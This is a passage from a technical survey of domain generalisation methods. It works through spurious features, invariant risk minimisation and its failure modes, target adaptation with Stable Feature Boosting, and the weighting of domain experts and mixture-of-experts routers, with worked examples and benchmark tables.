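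Even a dataset with a known misleading feature can be easy or hard depending on which domains it includes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports tests on Colored MNIST with a fourth domain added. When colour agreed with the label in 70 per cent of cases in the new domain, the standard methods still did far worse on the domain where the link between colour and label is reversed than on the others. When the link was also reversed in the new domain, with agreement in 20 per cent of cases, accuracy in the worst domain came much closer to the median.

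The accuracy of each feature in the pooled training data explains this. In the first test, where the reversed domain is hidden, colour agrees with the label 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time in the three source domains. Colour is therefore right 80 per cent of the time overall, compared with 75 per cent for shape, so ordinary training produces a model that relies on colour. In the second test the rates are 90, 80 and 20 per cent. Colour is then right only 63 per cent of the time, and ordinary training should produce a model that relies on shape, without matching, experts or other special treatment.

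## Can the training domains reveal which features to trust?

Feature matching and domain experts both use differences between the source domains, but they rest on different assumptions about what those differences show. In a small enough example, we can calculate what each approach would do and compare it with ordinary training.

### Three cues and two possible targets

This example and its numbers are invented. Every domain contains equal numbers of pictures of dogs and fish. Each picture has three cues (the animal's shape, the background and the colour), and each cue indicates either "dog" or "fish". The cues are independent given the class, so a misleading background does not make a misleading shape more likely. A representation either keeps a cue whole or drops it. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which each cue indicates the correct class.

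| Domain | Shape | Background | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 75 | 90 | 90 |
| Source B | 75 | 90 | 80 |
| Source C | 75 | 50 | 70 |
| Target, case 1 | 75 | 90 | 10 |
| Target, case 2 | 75 | 50 | 10 |

Colour is spurious in both cases. The background is an informative domain-specific feature in case 1, but in case 2 it is no better than chance.

With unlimited data, ordinary training would learn the best rule for the pooled sources, which is a majority vote of shape, background and colour. In these sources, background and colour both indicate "dog" for 62.7 per cent of dogs and 6 per cent of fish, so the odds that such a picture shows a dog are about 10 to 1. A shape that indicates "fish" divides these odds by 3, but "dog" remains more likely. If background and colour conflict, they nearly cancel out, and the best prediction follows the shape. In case 1, the majority vote is correct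 when shape and background are both right (67.5 per cent of pictures), or when only one of them is right and colour is too (3 per cent), for a total of 70.5 per cent. In case 2, the total is 37.5 + 5 = 42.5 per cent.

Three domain experts do no better. An expert that has learned its own domain perfectly weights each cue by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the cue's accuracy in that domain. Averaged over the three experts, the weights are 1.10 for shape, 1.46 for background and 1.48 for colour. Any two cues together outweigh the third, so the averaged experts again follow a majority vote. Averaging the experts' probabilities instead of their weights gives the same rule.

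Marginal matching allows the model to use any single cue, because each cue indicates "dog" in half the pictures of every domain. It rules out every pair of cues, because how often the two agree varies between domains. Shape and background, for example, agree in 70 per cent of the pictures in A and B but only 50 per cent in C. The model can therefore keep only one cue, and colour is the most accurate in the pooled sources, at 80 per cent, but is right only 10 per cent of the time in the target.

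Class-conditional matching over all three domains keeps only shape, the one cue whose link to the class never changes. A method that matches within groups of domains might match only A and B, in which case it would also keep the background. When shape and background conflict, the model follows the background because it is the more accurate cue, so the model is exactly as accurate as the background alone.

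| Approach | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.5 | 42.5 |
| Three experts, averaged log-odds | 70.5 | 42.5 |
| Marginal matching | 10 | 10 |
| Class-conditional matching in A, B and C | 75 | 75 |
| Class-conditional matching in A and B only | 90 | 50 |
| Correct choice between the last two models | 90 | 75 |

The last row requires someone to know which case applies. The source domains are identical in the two cases, so any method that trains on them alone must produce the same predictor in both. Among the rules that ignore colour, following the background is best in case 1 and following the shape is best in case 2, and no single rule is best in both. More pictures from A, B and C or a larger backbone would not help. Johansson and colleagues' example of points in a square has the same problem.

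The choice then depends on beliefs about the target. Keeping the background gains 15 points in case 1 and loses 25 in case 2, so it raises expected accuracy only if the probability of case 1 exceeds 62.5 per cent. The background is informative in two of the three source domains (67 per cent). This gives a very slight reason to keep it if the target is regarded as another draw from the same population as the source domains, although three domains are far too few to estimate such a probability. Someone who wants to limit the error in the worst domain should drop it.

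### One classifier that is best in every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, takes the second view. Its aim of finding one classifier that is best in every source domain can be written as

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\sum_{d=1}^{S}R_d(w\circ\phi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_d(\bar w\circ\phi)\;\text{ for every } d$$

Here R_d is the average loss in source domain d. For the usual loss functions, the condition means that the expected label for a given value of the representation is the same in every domain where that value occurs. Matching methods instead compare how often each value occurs across domains, either overall or within each class.

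Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which the task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. X₁ is random with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The value of σ² is 10 in the first source domain and 20 in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in both domains, but the best prediction from X₂ alone is 0.952·X₂ in the first and 0.976·X₂ in the second. IRM therefore keeps X₁ and drops X₂. Marginal matching would penalise X₁ because its variance doubles between the domains, even though its relationship to Y is stable.

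The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues train with a penalty instead. They multiply the predictor's output f by a number v, fixed at 1, and measure whether a small change in v would reduce the loss in any domain:

$$\min_{f}\;\sum_{d=1}^{S}\left[R_d(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_d(v f)}{\partial v}\Big|_{v=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

In the constructed example, suppose the labels are 1 and −1, the loss is half the squared error, and a model outputs a or −a depending on the colour. If colour is right with probability p, the derivative is a² − a(2p − 1). It is zero at a = 0.8 in source A, 0.6 in B and 0.4 in C, so no nonzero value of a makes it zero in all three. For shape, a = 0.5 does. Exact IRM therefore keeps shape and scores 75 per cent in both cases, the same as class-conditional matching.

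The two methods agree here because the classes are balanced. If dogs made up 80 per cent of one domain, a dog-like shape would mean a dog 92 per cent of the time there, compared with 75 per cent in a balanced domain. IRM would reject shape because of this difference, but class-conditional matching would still accept it because the error rates within each class are unchanged.

#### Where the penalty differs from the condition

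Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that the penalised version can behave quite differently from exact IRM. They reduce Colored MNIST to two cues, shape and colour. When shape is wrong 25 per cent of the time and colour 10 and 20 per cent in the two sources, both versions keep only shape. But suppose shape is wrong 10 per cent of the time and colour 20 and 25 per cent in the sources, then 90 per cent in the target. With half the squared error as the loss, the target losses are:

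| Method | Target loss |
|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| IRM with an ideally enforced penalty | 0.38 |

All three models predict the same classes, so they are equally accurate, but the third lets colour change its confidence the most.

The penalty fails because it constrains only one number per domain, the derivative. A model with two cues has two outputs to set, one for pictures where shape and colour agree and one for pictures where they conflict. Outputs of about 0.96 and 0.29 make the derivative zero in both source domains, although the model still uses colour. Adding more domains of this kind would not rule this model out, because the derivative is linear in colour's error rate, so if it is zero at two rates, it is zero at all of them.

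### How many source domains it takes

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls IRM "doubly underspecified" because training covers only some domains and only finitely many examples from each. Most theorists avoid the second problem by assuming unlimited data in each domain, and study how many domains are needed.

The number depends on how many unstable features there are. In the constructed example, the background is right 90 per cent of the time in both A and B, so a model trained only on those two would have no evidence against it. Only source C shows that the background can fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a spurious feature can look invariant if the source domains do not vary the relevant conditions. *DivIL* (2025) describes the opposite error, "over-invariance", in which a strong penalty and too few varied domains lead a model to discard stable features as well.

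#### Unstable features that cancel out

Some combination of unstable features may stay the same across the source domains even if each feature varies. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski use this to prove a limit on IRM in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). In their model, every feature has a normal distribution within each class. The averages of the stable features are the same in every domain, while those of the unstable features change.

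Suppose there are two unstable features, each with variance 1. Their averages for dogs are 2 and 1 in the first domain, and 1 and 2 in the second. For fish, the averages have the opposite signs. Each feature's link to the label differs between the domains, but their sum has an average of 3 for dogs and −3 for fish in both, with a variance of 2. The best classifier using the sum is therefore the same in both domains, so IRM accepts the sum. If the averages are −2 and −1 for dogs in the target domain, that classifier will usually be wrong.

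A third domain, with averages of 2 and 2 for dogs, would rule this out. The combined average is the same in the first two domains only if the two features have equal weights, and those weights make it one-third higher in the new domain. In general, each new domain adds one equation that a misleading combination must satisfy. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski prove that with linear representations, apart from degenerate cases, IRM finds the best stable predictor if the number of source domains exceeds the number of unstable features. If it does not, and the domains' averages are linearly independent, some representation that uses unstable features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower source error than the stable predictor, so IRM ranks it higher.

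Arjovsky and colleagues had already shown that d − r + d/r domains are sufficient for a linear model, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of independent directions the representation keeps. With d = 100 and r = 10, that is 100 domains. They call this pessimistic, since two source domains were often enough in their experiments. Colored MNIST has more source domains (two) than known unstable features (one), but the standard image benchmarks have three to five source domains, and a photograph probably has far more than five unstable features.

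#### Networks that behave differently away from the training data

Counting equations no longer works for non-linear networks. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski construct a predictor that uses only stable features for inputs near any of the source domains and behaves like an ordinarily trained one everywhere else. In high dimensions, nearly all training examples lie near a source domain, so the IRM penalty is almost zero. With 1,000 unstable features and one choice of the size of the region around the sources, at most about three in a hundred trillion training examples fall outside it, so no realistic dataset would contain one. But in a target domain far enough from all the sources, the predictor uses the unstable features on nearly every input. Its error can exceed 97 per cent if those features' links to the label have reversed strongly enough.

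This proves that a bad solution can have nearly the same objective value as a good one, so a low penalty on the source domains cannot guarantee stable behaviour in a distant target. Training might not find the bad solution, since a network that switches rules so abruptly may be hard to reach by small steps.

#### Assumptions that reduce the number

The required number of domains falls sharply under stronger assumptions. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, extend the linear model by letting the covariances of the unstable features vary at random between domains, in every direction. Ordinary training and IRM can still fail unless there are more domains than unstable features. Class-conditional matching in stages needs a number that grows only with the logarithm:

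1. Split the source domains into small groups.
2. In the first group, find the largest set of feature directions whose covariances within each class match across its domains, and discard the rest.
3. Repeat with the next group, using only the directions that remain.
4. Stop when the known number of stable directions is left, and train a classifier on them.

A combination of unstable features that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. If each round halves the number of unstable directions, ten rounds reduce 1,000 of them to about one. The result supports class-conditional matching when the stable features have the same distribution within each class. It also relies on the random variation, which real domains could lack. In the constructed example, for instance, the background is equally accurate in A and B.

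Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, assume instead that the source and target domains are random draws from one population. They keep a feature only if its correlation with the label exceeds a threshold in every source domain. If each unreliable feature falls clearly below the threshold in more than 10 per cent of all domains, the chance that it passes in all d source domains is less than 0.9^d. If the correlations are known exactly, 89 source domains are enough to bring the chance of keeping any unreliable feature below 5 per cent with 547 features, and 160 are enough with a million.

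A related method penalised words whose correlation with the label varied between universities. It was tested on web pages from university computer science departments, where the task was to tell staff pages from student pages. The training pages came from four universities and the test pages from 100 others. The method generally had lower error than choosing words by correlation alone. One unreliable feature was the token "19", which indicated a student page because some universities' student pages had been downloaded at seven in the evening. The result is encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover it. With four training domains, a feature that fails in one domain out of ten would go unnoticed 66 per cent of the time.

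The choice of threshold is another assumption. In the constructed example, shape has a correlation of 0.5 with the class in every source domain, while the lowest correlations are 0.4 for colour and 0 for background. A threshold of 0.45 would keep only shape, but one of 0.35 would also keep colour, whose correlation with the class reverses in the target domain.

Stable features can sometimes be found without labels. *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances* (Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang, 2023) proves this for images that depend on hidden variables in a suitably simple way, if enough domains disturb the unstable variables at random. For ten hidden variables and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the paper's formula gives about 1,000 domains. "Stable" has a weaker meaning here, that a variable has the same distribution in every domain. All three cues in the constructed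 example, including colour, are stable in this sense.

### What unlabelled pictures from the target add

Unlabelled pictures from the target domain could settle which of the two cases applies, but a method that uses them is no longer domain generalisation in the strict sense. This is realistic for a hospital that can collect scans before anyone diagnoses them, but not for a system that has to be right on its first picture.

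The idea is to use shape as a noisy substitute for the missing labels. If the background is right with probability b, it agrees with the shape when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q=0.75\,b+0.25\,(1-b)\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{q-0.25}{0.5}$$

Shape and background agree in 70 per cent of the target pictures in case 1, which gives b = 0.9, and in 50 per cent in case 2, which gives b = 0.5. Shape and colour agree in 30 per cent in both cases, so colour is right 10 per cent of the time. Once the model reverses the colour cue, it is as useful as one that is right 90 per cent of the time.

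In case 1, the best rule is a majority vote of shape, background and reversed colour. It is right when background and reversed colour are both right (81 per cent of the time), or when only one of them is right and shape is too (13.5 per cent), for a total of 94.5 per cent. In case 2, the best rule gives background no weight and reversed colour more weight than shape, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. Choosing correctly between the two matched models gives lower accuracy, 90 per cent in case 1 and 75 per cent in case 2, because those models discard colour instead of reversing it.

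Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, turn this idea into a general method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB). On the source domains, it learns a stable predictor, using IRM for example, and a separate set of unstable features U. In the target, it does the following:

1. Give each unlabelled picture a provisional label Ŷ with the stable predictor.
2. Train a classifier to predict the provisional labels from the unstable features.
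3. Correct this classifier for the errors in the provisional labels.
4. Add the log-odds of the stable and the corrected unstable predictions, and subtract the log-odds of the class frequencies.

With two classes, 0 and 1, the correction in the third step is

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid U)=\frac{\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid U)+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}$$

where ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of correct provisional labels in the two classes. In the constructed example both are 0.75, and the formula becomes the one above. Without the correction, the model would treat the background in case 1 as 70 per cent accurate instead of 90.

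The stable predictor can be weak, but the method then requires more pictures. With 400 pictures, the agreement rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Dividing by 0.5 doubles this, so the estimate of the background's accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. If shape were right only 55 per cent of the time, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error would be about 25 points.

#### When the correction fails

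The method rests on three assumptions about the target:

- The stable features have the same link to the label as in the sources.
- They help to predict the label there.
- They are independent of the unstable features within each class.

Unlabelled pictures cannot confirm the first assumption. Suppose all the links were reversed from case 1, so that shape was right 25 per cent of the time, background 10 per cent and colour 90 per cent. The three cues would agree exactly as often as in case 1, so the method would choose the same rule, which would now be right 5.5 per cent of the time. A change in class frequencies can also break this assumption, as it does for IRM.

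The third assumption can fail in more ordinary ways. Suppose the sea hides dogs' legs, so that half the dogs in the sea are shaped like fish, while every dog indoors is recognisable. Similarly, half the fish indoors are shaped like dogs, while every fish in the sea is recognisable. The background is unrelated to the class, as in case 2. Shape is still right 75 per cent of the time, but it also agrees with the background in 75 per cent of pictures, so the formula gives the background an accuracy of 100 per cent. A model that trusted this figure would rely on the background and be right only half the time.

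#### Tests of Stable Feature Boosting

The table shows target accuracy in per cent. In both synthetic datasets, the stable feature predicts the label correctly 75 per cent of the time, and the best possible accuracy is 90 per cent. The PACS figures are averages over the four hidden domains.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM | SFB before adaptation | SFB after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
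| Synthetic, independent features | 9.9 | 74.9 | 74.7 | 89.2 |
| Synthetic, dependent features | 11.6 | 69.6 | 74.9 | 88.6 |
| Colored MNIST, colour reversed | 27.9 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 88.1 |
| PACS | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.8 | 81.2 |

On the first three datasets, adaptation recovered most of what the unstable feature could contribute. It did so even where the features depended on each other within each class, perhaps because the dependence was weak in that target domain. But each of these datasets has one known unstable feature. For the synthetic datasets, the researchers also chose the settings using a labelled validation domain where that feature was much less reliable than in training.

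On PACS, adaptation raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points on each hidden domain. The ordinary model did not improve when it learned from its own provisional labels (it averaged 77.6 per cent), so access to target pictures alone does not explain the gain. Nobody knows whether the features in PACS meet the assumptions. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues found that all the methods performed about equally well once properly tuned.

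## How should the experts be weighted in an unseen domain?

Domain experts are useful in a new domain only if those that suit it get enough weight. DAEL weights all experts equally. *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) proved that any fixed weighting can fail badly, even if every expert is perfect in its own domain.

Their example has two possible inputs, a and b, whose correct answers are 1 and 0. One source domain contains only a, and its expert always answers 1. The other contains only b, and its expert always answers 0, so neither expert makes a mistake on its own domain. In the target domain, a and b are equally common. If the first expert has weight z and the second has 1 − z, the combined answer is z for both inputs. It is off by 1 − z on a and by z on b, so the average error is 1/2 whatever z is.

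The error disappears if the weights depend on the input. Since a never occurs in the second domain, the first expert should decide alone on a, and the second should decide alone on b. The general rule is

$$h_z(x)=\sum_{i}\frac{z_i D_i(x)}{\sum_j z_j D_j(x)}\,h_i(x)$$

where h_i is the expert for domain i, D_i(x) is the density of the input x in that domain, and the numbers z_i add up to 1. Suppose a picture has density 0.08 among photographs and 0.02 among sketches. With equal z, the photograph expert gets a weight of 0.8. If z is 0.2 for photographs and 0.8 for sketches, the two experts get equal weights.

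By Bayes' rule, each weight is the probability that x came from domain i, if the domains occur in the proportions z. A classifier that predicts the domain can estimate this probability without the densities, which are very hard to estimate for images.

### What density weighting guarantees

Suppose each expert has an average loss of at most ε in its own domain, each input has the same correct answer in every domain, and the target is a mixture of the sources. If z equals the true mixture proportions, the combined experts' average loss on the target is also at most ε for any convex loss. Each expert then has a large weight only on inputs that come mostly from its own domain.

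The proportions are usually unknown. With equal z and k experts, the loss is at most kε, so combining three experts with a loss of 0.05 each could give a loss of up to 0.15. Mansour and colleagues prove that a better z exists, which keeps the loss at most about ε on every mixture. They use a fixed-point theorem to show that for some z, the combined rule has nearly the same loss in every source domain. On the mixture with proportions z, the loss is at most about ε. Since the losses in the source domains are nearly equal, each of them is also at most about ε, and so is the loss on any other mixture.

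This proof doesn't show how to find z, and the right z depends on the correct answers. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) gives an algorithm that found the weights within seconds in one of its experiments.

The guarantee also depends on the target being a mixture, which few real targets are. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020) relax this condition slightly, requiring only that the target be relatively close to a mixture. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) extends the theory to arbitrary targets by measuring how far the target is from the sources.

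A simple bound of this kind applies when no input is more than C times as common in the target as in some mixture of the sources. The loss on the target is then at most C times the loss on that mixture, so the guarantee weakens as C grows. If the loss on the mixture is 0.02 and C = 5, the target loss is at most 0.1. With C = 50 the bound is 1, which is no guarantee if the loss is an error rate. If the target contains inputs that never occur in the sources, C is infinite.

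The mixture condition fails on PACS, for example, because the hidden style differs from all the source styles. Weighting experts with a domain classifier is perfect in the two-point example, but in the LFME paper's tests on PACS, it made separate experts 3.4 points less accurate than equal weighting did.

### Weights from known relations between domains

Sometimes people know how a new domain relates to the old ones before they have any data from it. A new country has a place on the map, and a newly discovered protein may have known relatives. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, use this kind of information to set the weights. Their method, D3G, has a shared encoder and a separate head for each training domain. If a_dt is the strength of the relation between training domain d and test domain t, the prediction for an input x is

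$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_d a_{dt}\,f^{(d)}(x)}{\sum_d a_{dt}}$$

Suppose three countries have relations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to a new country, and their heads give probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 that a satellite image shows a school. The weighted prediction is 1.03/1.5 = 0.69, and the plain average is 0.5.

The relations also weight the heads during training. Each head learns from its own domain, and an additional loss trains the weighted average of the other heads to predict the correct label. This resembles DAEL's collaborative loss, except that closely related domains get more weight, so a country with little data can benefit from its neighbours.

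The relations have two parts. The fixed part comes directly from descriptions of the domains, such as the distance between countries or a network of protein interactions. A small neural network learns the other part from the same descriptions. Turkey, for example, is close to Syria and Saudi Arabia, but European styles have influenced its buildings. After training, the learned part weakened Turkey's relation to both countries.

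#### A test with the same number of heads

Yao and colleagues kept the same heads and tested different weights for them. The table gives accuracy in the worst region for two sets of satellite images, and the area under the ROC curve for two subsets of a dataset about which molecules bind to which proteins. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that the model ranks a positive example above a negative one. All figures are percentages.

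| Data | Ordinary training | Equal weights | Fixed relations | Learned relations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, Asia | 26.1 | 26.9 | 27.4 | 21.2 | 28.1 |
| Satellite images, worldwide | 34.9 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 36.4 | 39.5 |
| Proteins, PPI>50 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 78.7 |
| Proteins, PPI>100 | 71.9 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 75.6 | 77.2 |

This comparison is the best evidence here that the weights themselves matter, because extra capacity cannot explain the difference between equal weights and relations. The relations accounted for nearly all of D3G's gain over ordinary training on the worldwide images, and more than half of it on the other three datasets. However, the relations also affect the training loss, so the comparison does not show how much they would help if used only at test time.

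Yao and colleagues conclude that learned relations alone are worse than no relations, but their results show this only for the Asian images. On the other three datasets, learned relations did better than equal weights. The Asian set covers only 18 countries, so the network may have had too few pairs of domains to learn from.

Relations between domains can also help without experts. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary model on source data weighted by relation to the test domain. The fine-tuned model beat ordinary training on all four datasets, though it did worse than D3G.

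D3G needs the identity of each test domain and a description of it. This is more than the strict definition of domain generalisation allows, but less than domain adaptation requires, since D3G uses no target inputs in training. The other methods in the comparison received the same descriptions as extra input features, so extra information alone does not explain D3G's advantage.

The theory behind D3G assumes that domains with similar descriptions need similar heads. It also assumes that some training domains are close to the test domain, which becomes unlikely when descriptions have many dimensions. Suppose 100 training domains are spread evenly over descriptions with values between 0 and 1, and a neighbour must be within 0.1 on every dimension. Away from the edges, a new domain has 20 neighbours on average with one dimension, but only 0.03 with five.

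### Domains made of smaller parts

A new hospital may differ from every earlier one but still have familiar stains, scanners and kinds of tissue. Föll, Dubatovka and colleagues (2022), in *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization*, therefore assume that every domain is a mixture of the same elementary distributions. This is weaker than Mansour and colleagues' condition that the target is a mixture of the sources. If 80 per cent of the slides in one source and 60 per cent in another have a dark stain, a target with 20 per cent is not a mixture of the two sources, but it is a mixture of dark and light slides.

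Nobody tells the model what the elementary distributions are. Their layer has several gated domain units, each with its own classifier and a small set of learned vectors that stand for typical examples from one elementary distribution. For a new input, the layer does the following:

1. Compute the input's features with the shared encoder.
2. Use a kernel to measure how similar these features are to each unit's vectors.
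3. Turn the similarities into weights.
4. Add up the classifiers' outputs with those weights.

An extra loss trains the units' vectors to represent the source data well. The procedure doesn't need domain labels.

Föll and colleagues tested ten units on five collections of digits, holding out one collection at a time. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the version with cosine similarity and a pretrained encoder.

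| Hidden collection | Ordinary training | Ordinary ensemble | Gated units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| MNIST-M | 63.0 | 62.9 | 69.4 |
| SVHN | 70.2 | 72.0 | 79.7 |
| USPS | 93.7 | 95.2 | 96.4 |
| Synthetic digits | 83.6 | 83.8 | 87.9 |

The comparison with the ensemble makes it less likely that the gain comes only from having more classifiers. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, which would require a comparison with the same units weighted equally.

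On WILDS, a collection of datasets with more realistic shifts, the evidence is weaker. Föll and colleagues tested six versions of the layer, and five scored below ordinary training on tumour images from an unseen hospital, although they describe the layer as consistently better than ordinary training. For the worst region in a set of satellite images, the best version scored 34.4 per cent, above ordinary training at 31.3 but almost the same as the ordinary ensemble at 34.3. The largest gain was in predicting wealth from satellite images, where the correlation with the true values rose from 0.45 to 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the ensemble. Even this gain is uncertain, because the result had a standard deviation of 0.13.

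### Experts for parts of a picture

Experts need not correspond to domains. In GMoE, the mixture of experts that served as a baseline for MESSI, they process parts of a picture. Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Are Domain Generalizable Learners*, built GMoE from a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small patches and processes them together. In two of the later layers, they replaced the usual processing of each patch with a set of experts. A router scores the experts for each patch and uses only those with the highest scores. GMoE trains in the ordinary way on pooled data, with an added loss that balances the use of the experts.

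#### The argument about architecture

Li, Shen and colleagues argue that a network's architecture affects which of two rules it learns when both fit the training data. For example, a network could recognise elephants in ImageNet by their grey skin or by their trunk and large ears, but the second rule still works for drawings in DomainNet, where an elephant may not be grey. If the network needs fewer examples to learn the second rule than the first, ordinary training should find the second. They cite evidence that convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 favour texture while transformers favour shape, which would explain why transformers do better on some of these datasets.

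To recognise an elephant, a network has to apply different tests to different parts of the image, and a mixture of experts can divide these tests among its experts. In one theory, the number of examples needed is N + 1 times the number needed for the hardest part, where N is the number of experts. Suppose the router is easy to learn and a single expert would need 1,000 examples for the whole task. The total with one expert is then 2 × 1,000 = 2,000. If six experts divide the task so that each needs 100 examples, the total falls to 7 × 100 = 700. With 20 experts that need 80 each, it rises to 21 × 80 = 1,680.

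The theorem assumes that every feature in the target domain also occurs in training, and that there is a limit, like the constant C above, on how much more common any feature can be in the target. Quick drawings of elephants satisfy this assumption if the network recognises ears and trunks in them, but the theorem gives no guarantee for features that never occurred in training.

#### How much comes from the experts

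The table shows accuracy in per cent, with all three models trained in the ordinary way and selected on source data.

| Model | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Vision transformer | 86.2 | 79.7 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 65.5 |
| GMoE | 88.1 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 48.5 | 48.7 | 67.9 |

The experts added 2.5 points to the transformer's average, and more than half of this came from TerraIncognita, where the transformer alone did much worse than ResNet-50. GMoE needs only about 4 per cent more computation than the transformer, but it has more parameters, so the gain could come from routing, the extra capacity or both.

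Li, Shen and colleagues also trained the models on DomainNet's paintings alone, so the experts could not specialise by domain. Average accuracy over the other five domains was 31.9 per cent for GMoE and 31.4 for the transformer. On quick drawings, which look least like paintings, GMoE scored only 5.3 per cent and the transformer 5.0.

### An adapter for every input

Radwan, Soliman and colleagues (2026), in *MoE²*, go further and assemble a different network for each picture. Their starting point is a fixed CLIP model with several adapter experts, each of which is itself a set of small mixtures of adapters. The outer router compares the picture's CLIP embedding φ(x) with a learned prototype vector v_k for each expert. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the weights are

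$$w_k(x)=\frac{\exp(\phi(x)\cdot v_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\phi(x)\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

The method averages the adapters' parameters with these weights, inserts the result into the CLIP model and makes one prediction.

The temperature τ determines how much more weight the router gives to the best match. Radwan and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best. At that setting, if a picture has a similarity of 0.8 to one prototype and 0.6 to three others, the router gives the first expert a weight of 0.33 and the others 0.22 each, which is close to a plain average.

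#### Is a fixed representation the problem?

Radwan and colleagues justify this design with a result about kernels, or similarity functions. For any fixed kernel, there is some target distribution for which it is not the best choice. They argue that a model should therefore adapt its kernel to each input. If K_k is the kernel of expert k, the combined kernel is approximately

$$K(x,x')=\sum_k w_k(x)\,w_k(x')\,K_k(x,x')$$

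But the functions w_k and K_k no longer change after training, so this is also a fixed kernel. It may be more flexible than the kernel of a single adapter, but the result about fixed kernels still applies. The router gives a picture the same weights whatever target domain it comes from, so it cannot distinguish the two targets in the constructed example with three cues, where the correct choice is worth 15 points in one case and 25 in the other.

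Their other main argument is that the router's weights approach the ideal ones as the number of experts K grows. The squared error falls in proportion to K^(−4/(d+4)), where d is the number of dimensions of the embedding. With d = 512, a common size for CLIP embeddings, halving the error would take 2^129 times as many experts. Even with d = 20, it would take 64 times as many. The result therefore has little bearing on a router with four or five experts. The analysis also treats the model as an average of the experts' predictions, whereas the method averages their parameters, which generally gives a different prediction.

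#### What the experiments control for

MoE², which has 93 million parameters, averaged 78.1 per cent on the five standard datasets. SIMPLE+ got the same score by selecting from a pool of pretrained models with more than a billion parameters in total. Ordinary fine-tuning of a CLIP model scored 67.1 per cent and a simple low-rank adapter scored 74.7, so most of MoE²'s gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from using adapters. The pretraining may also differ between methods, because Radwan and colleagues describe their backbone as CLIP in one comparison and as a version trained on the LAION-2B dataset in another.

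Radwan and colleagues compared MoE² with plain mixtures of adapters on OfficeHome to check whether size explains the result. The plain mixtures had up to 10.7 million parameters, compared with 7.4 million for MoE², but never matched its accuracy, so size is an unlikely explanation. The comparison does not show that choosing weights for each picture helps, because they did not test MoE² with equal weights. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.7, which makes the weights more equal, lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

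### What each router does far from every source

Most of these routers compare the experts with one another without measuring whether any of them suits the input. In D3G, relations of 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01 give the same prediction as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. In MoE², similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 to two prototypes give the same weights as 0.9 and 0.7. A router can therefore treat a new domain as if it belonged to one expert when it is only slightly less foreign to that expert than to the others.

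Density weighting can be extremely confident even when an input is far from every source domain, because the weights depend only on how likely the sources are relative to each other. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, and two sources have normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2. At x = 10, the second density is about 66 million times the first, so the second expert gets practically all the weight, even though the input is eight standard deviations from the mean of that expert's domain and very unlikely under both sources.

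To avoid dividing by zero in their proof, Mansour and colleagues add a small uniform density to the formula and divide it equally between the experts. This is also a partial remedy, because each expert gets nearly the same weight where all the source densities are much smaller than the added density. If the added density is a millionth at x = 10, both experts get a weight of one half.

The gated units behave differently depending on how they turn similarity into weights. Föll and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, which falls towards zero with distance, so their formulas imply the following for features far from every unit:

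| Rule for the weights | Far from every unit |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, then softmax | Equal weights |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, then softmax | Constant weights that favour units with more widely spread vectors |
| Projection without normalisation | All weights close to zero |

With the third rule, the scores for all classes also approach zero if the individual classifiers' outputs do not grow too fast. The prediction is then close to a uniform guess, which at least indicates that the input is unfamiliar. D3G's theory similarly sets the prediction to zero when a test domain has no neighbours. But an unfamiliar picture can have familiar features. For example, the encoder may give a watercolour dog features similar to those of photographed fish, and a router that uses only the features would then give a large weight to the wrong expert.

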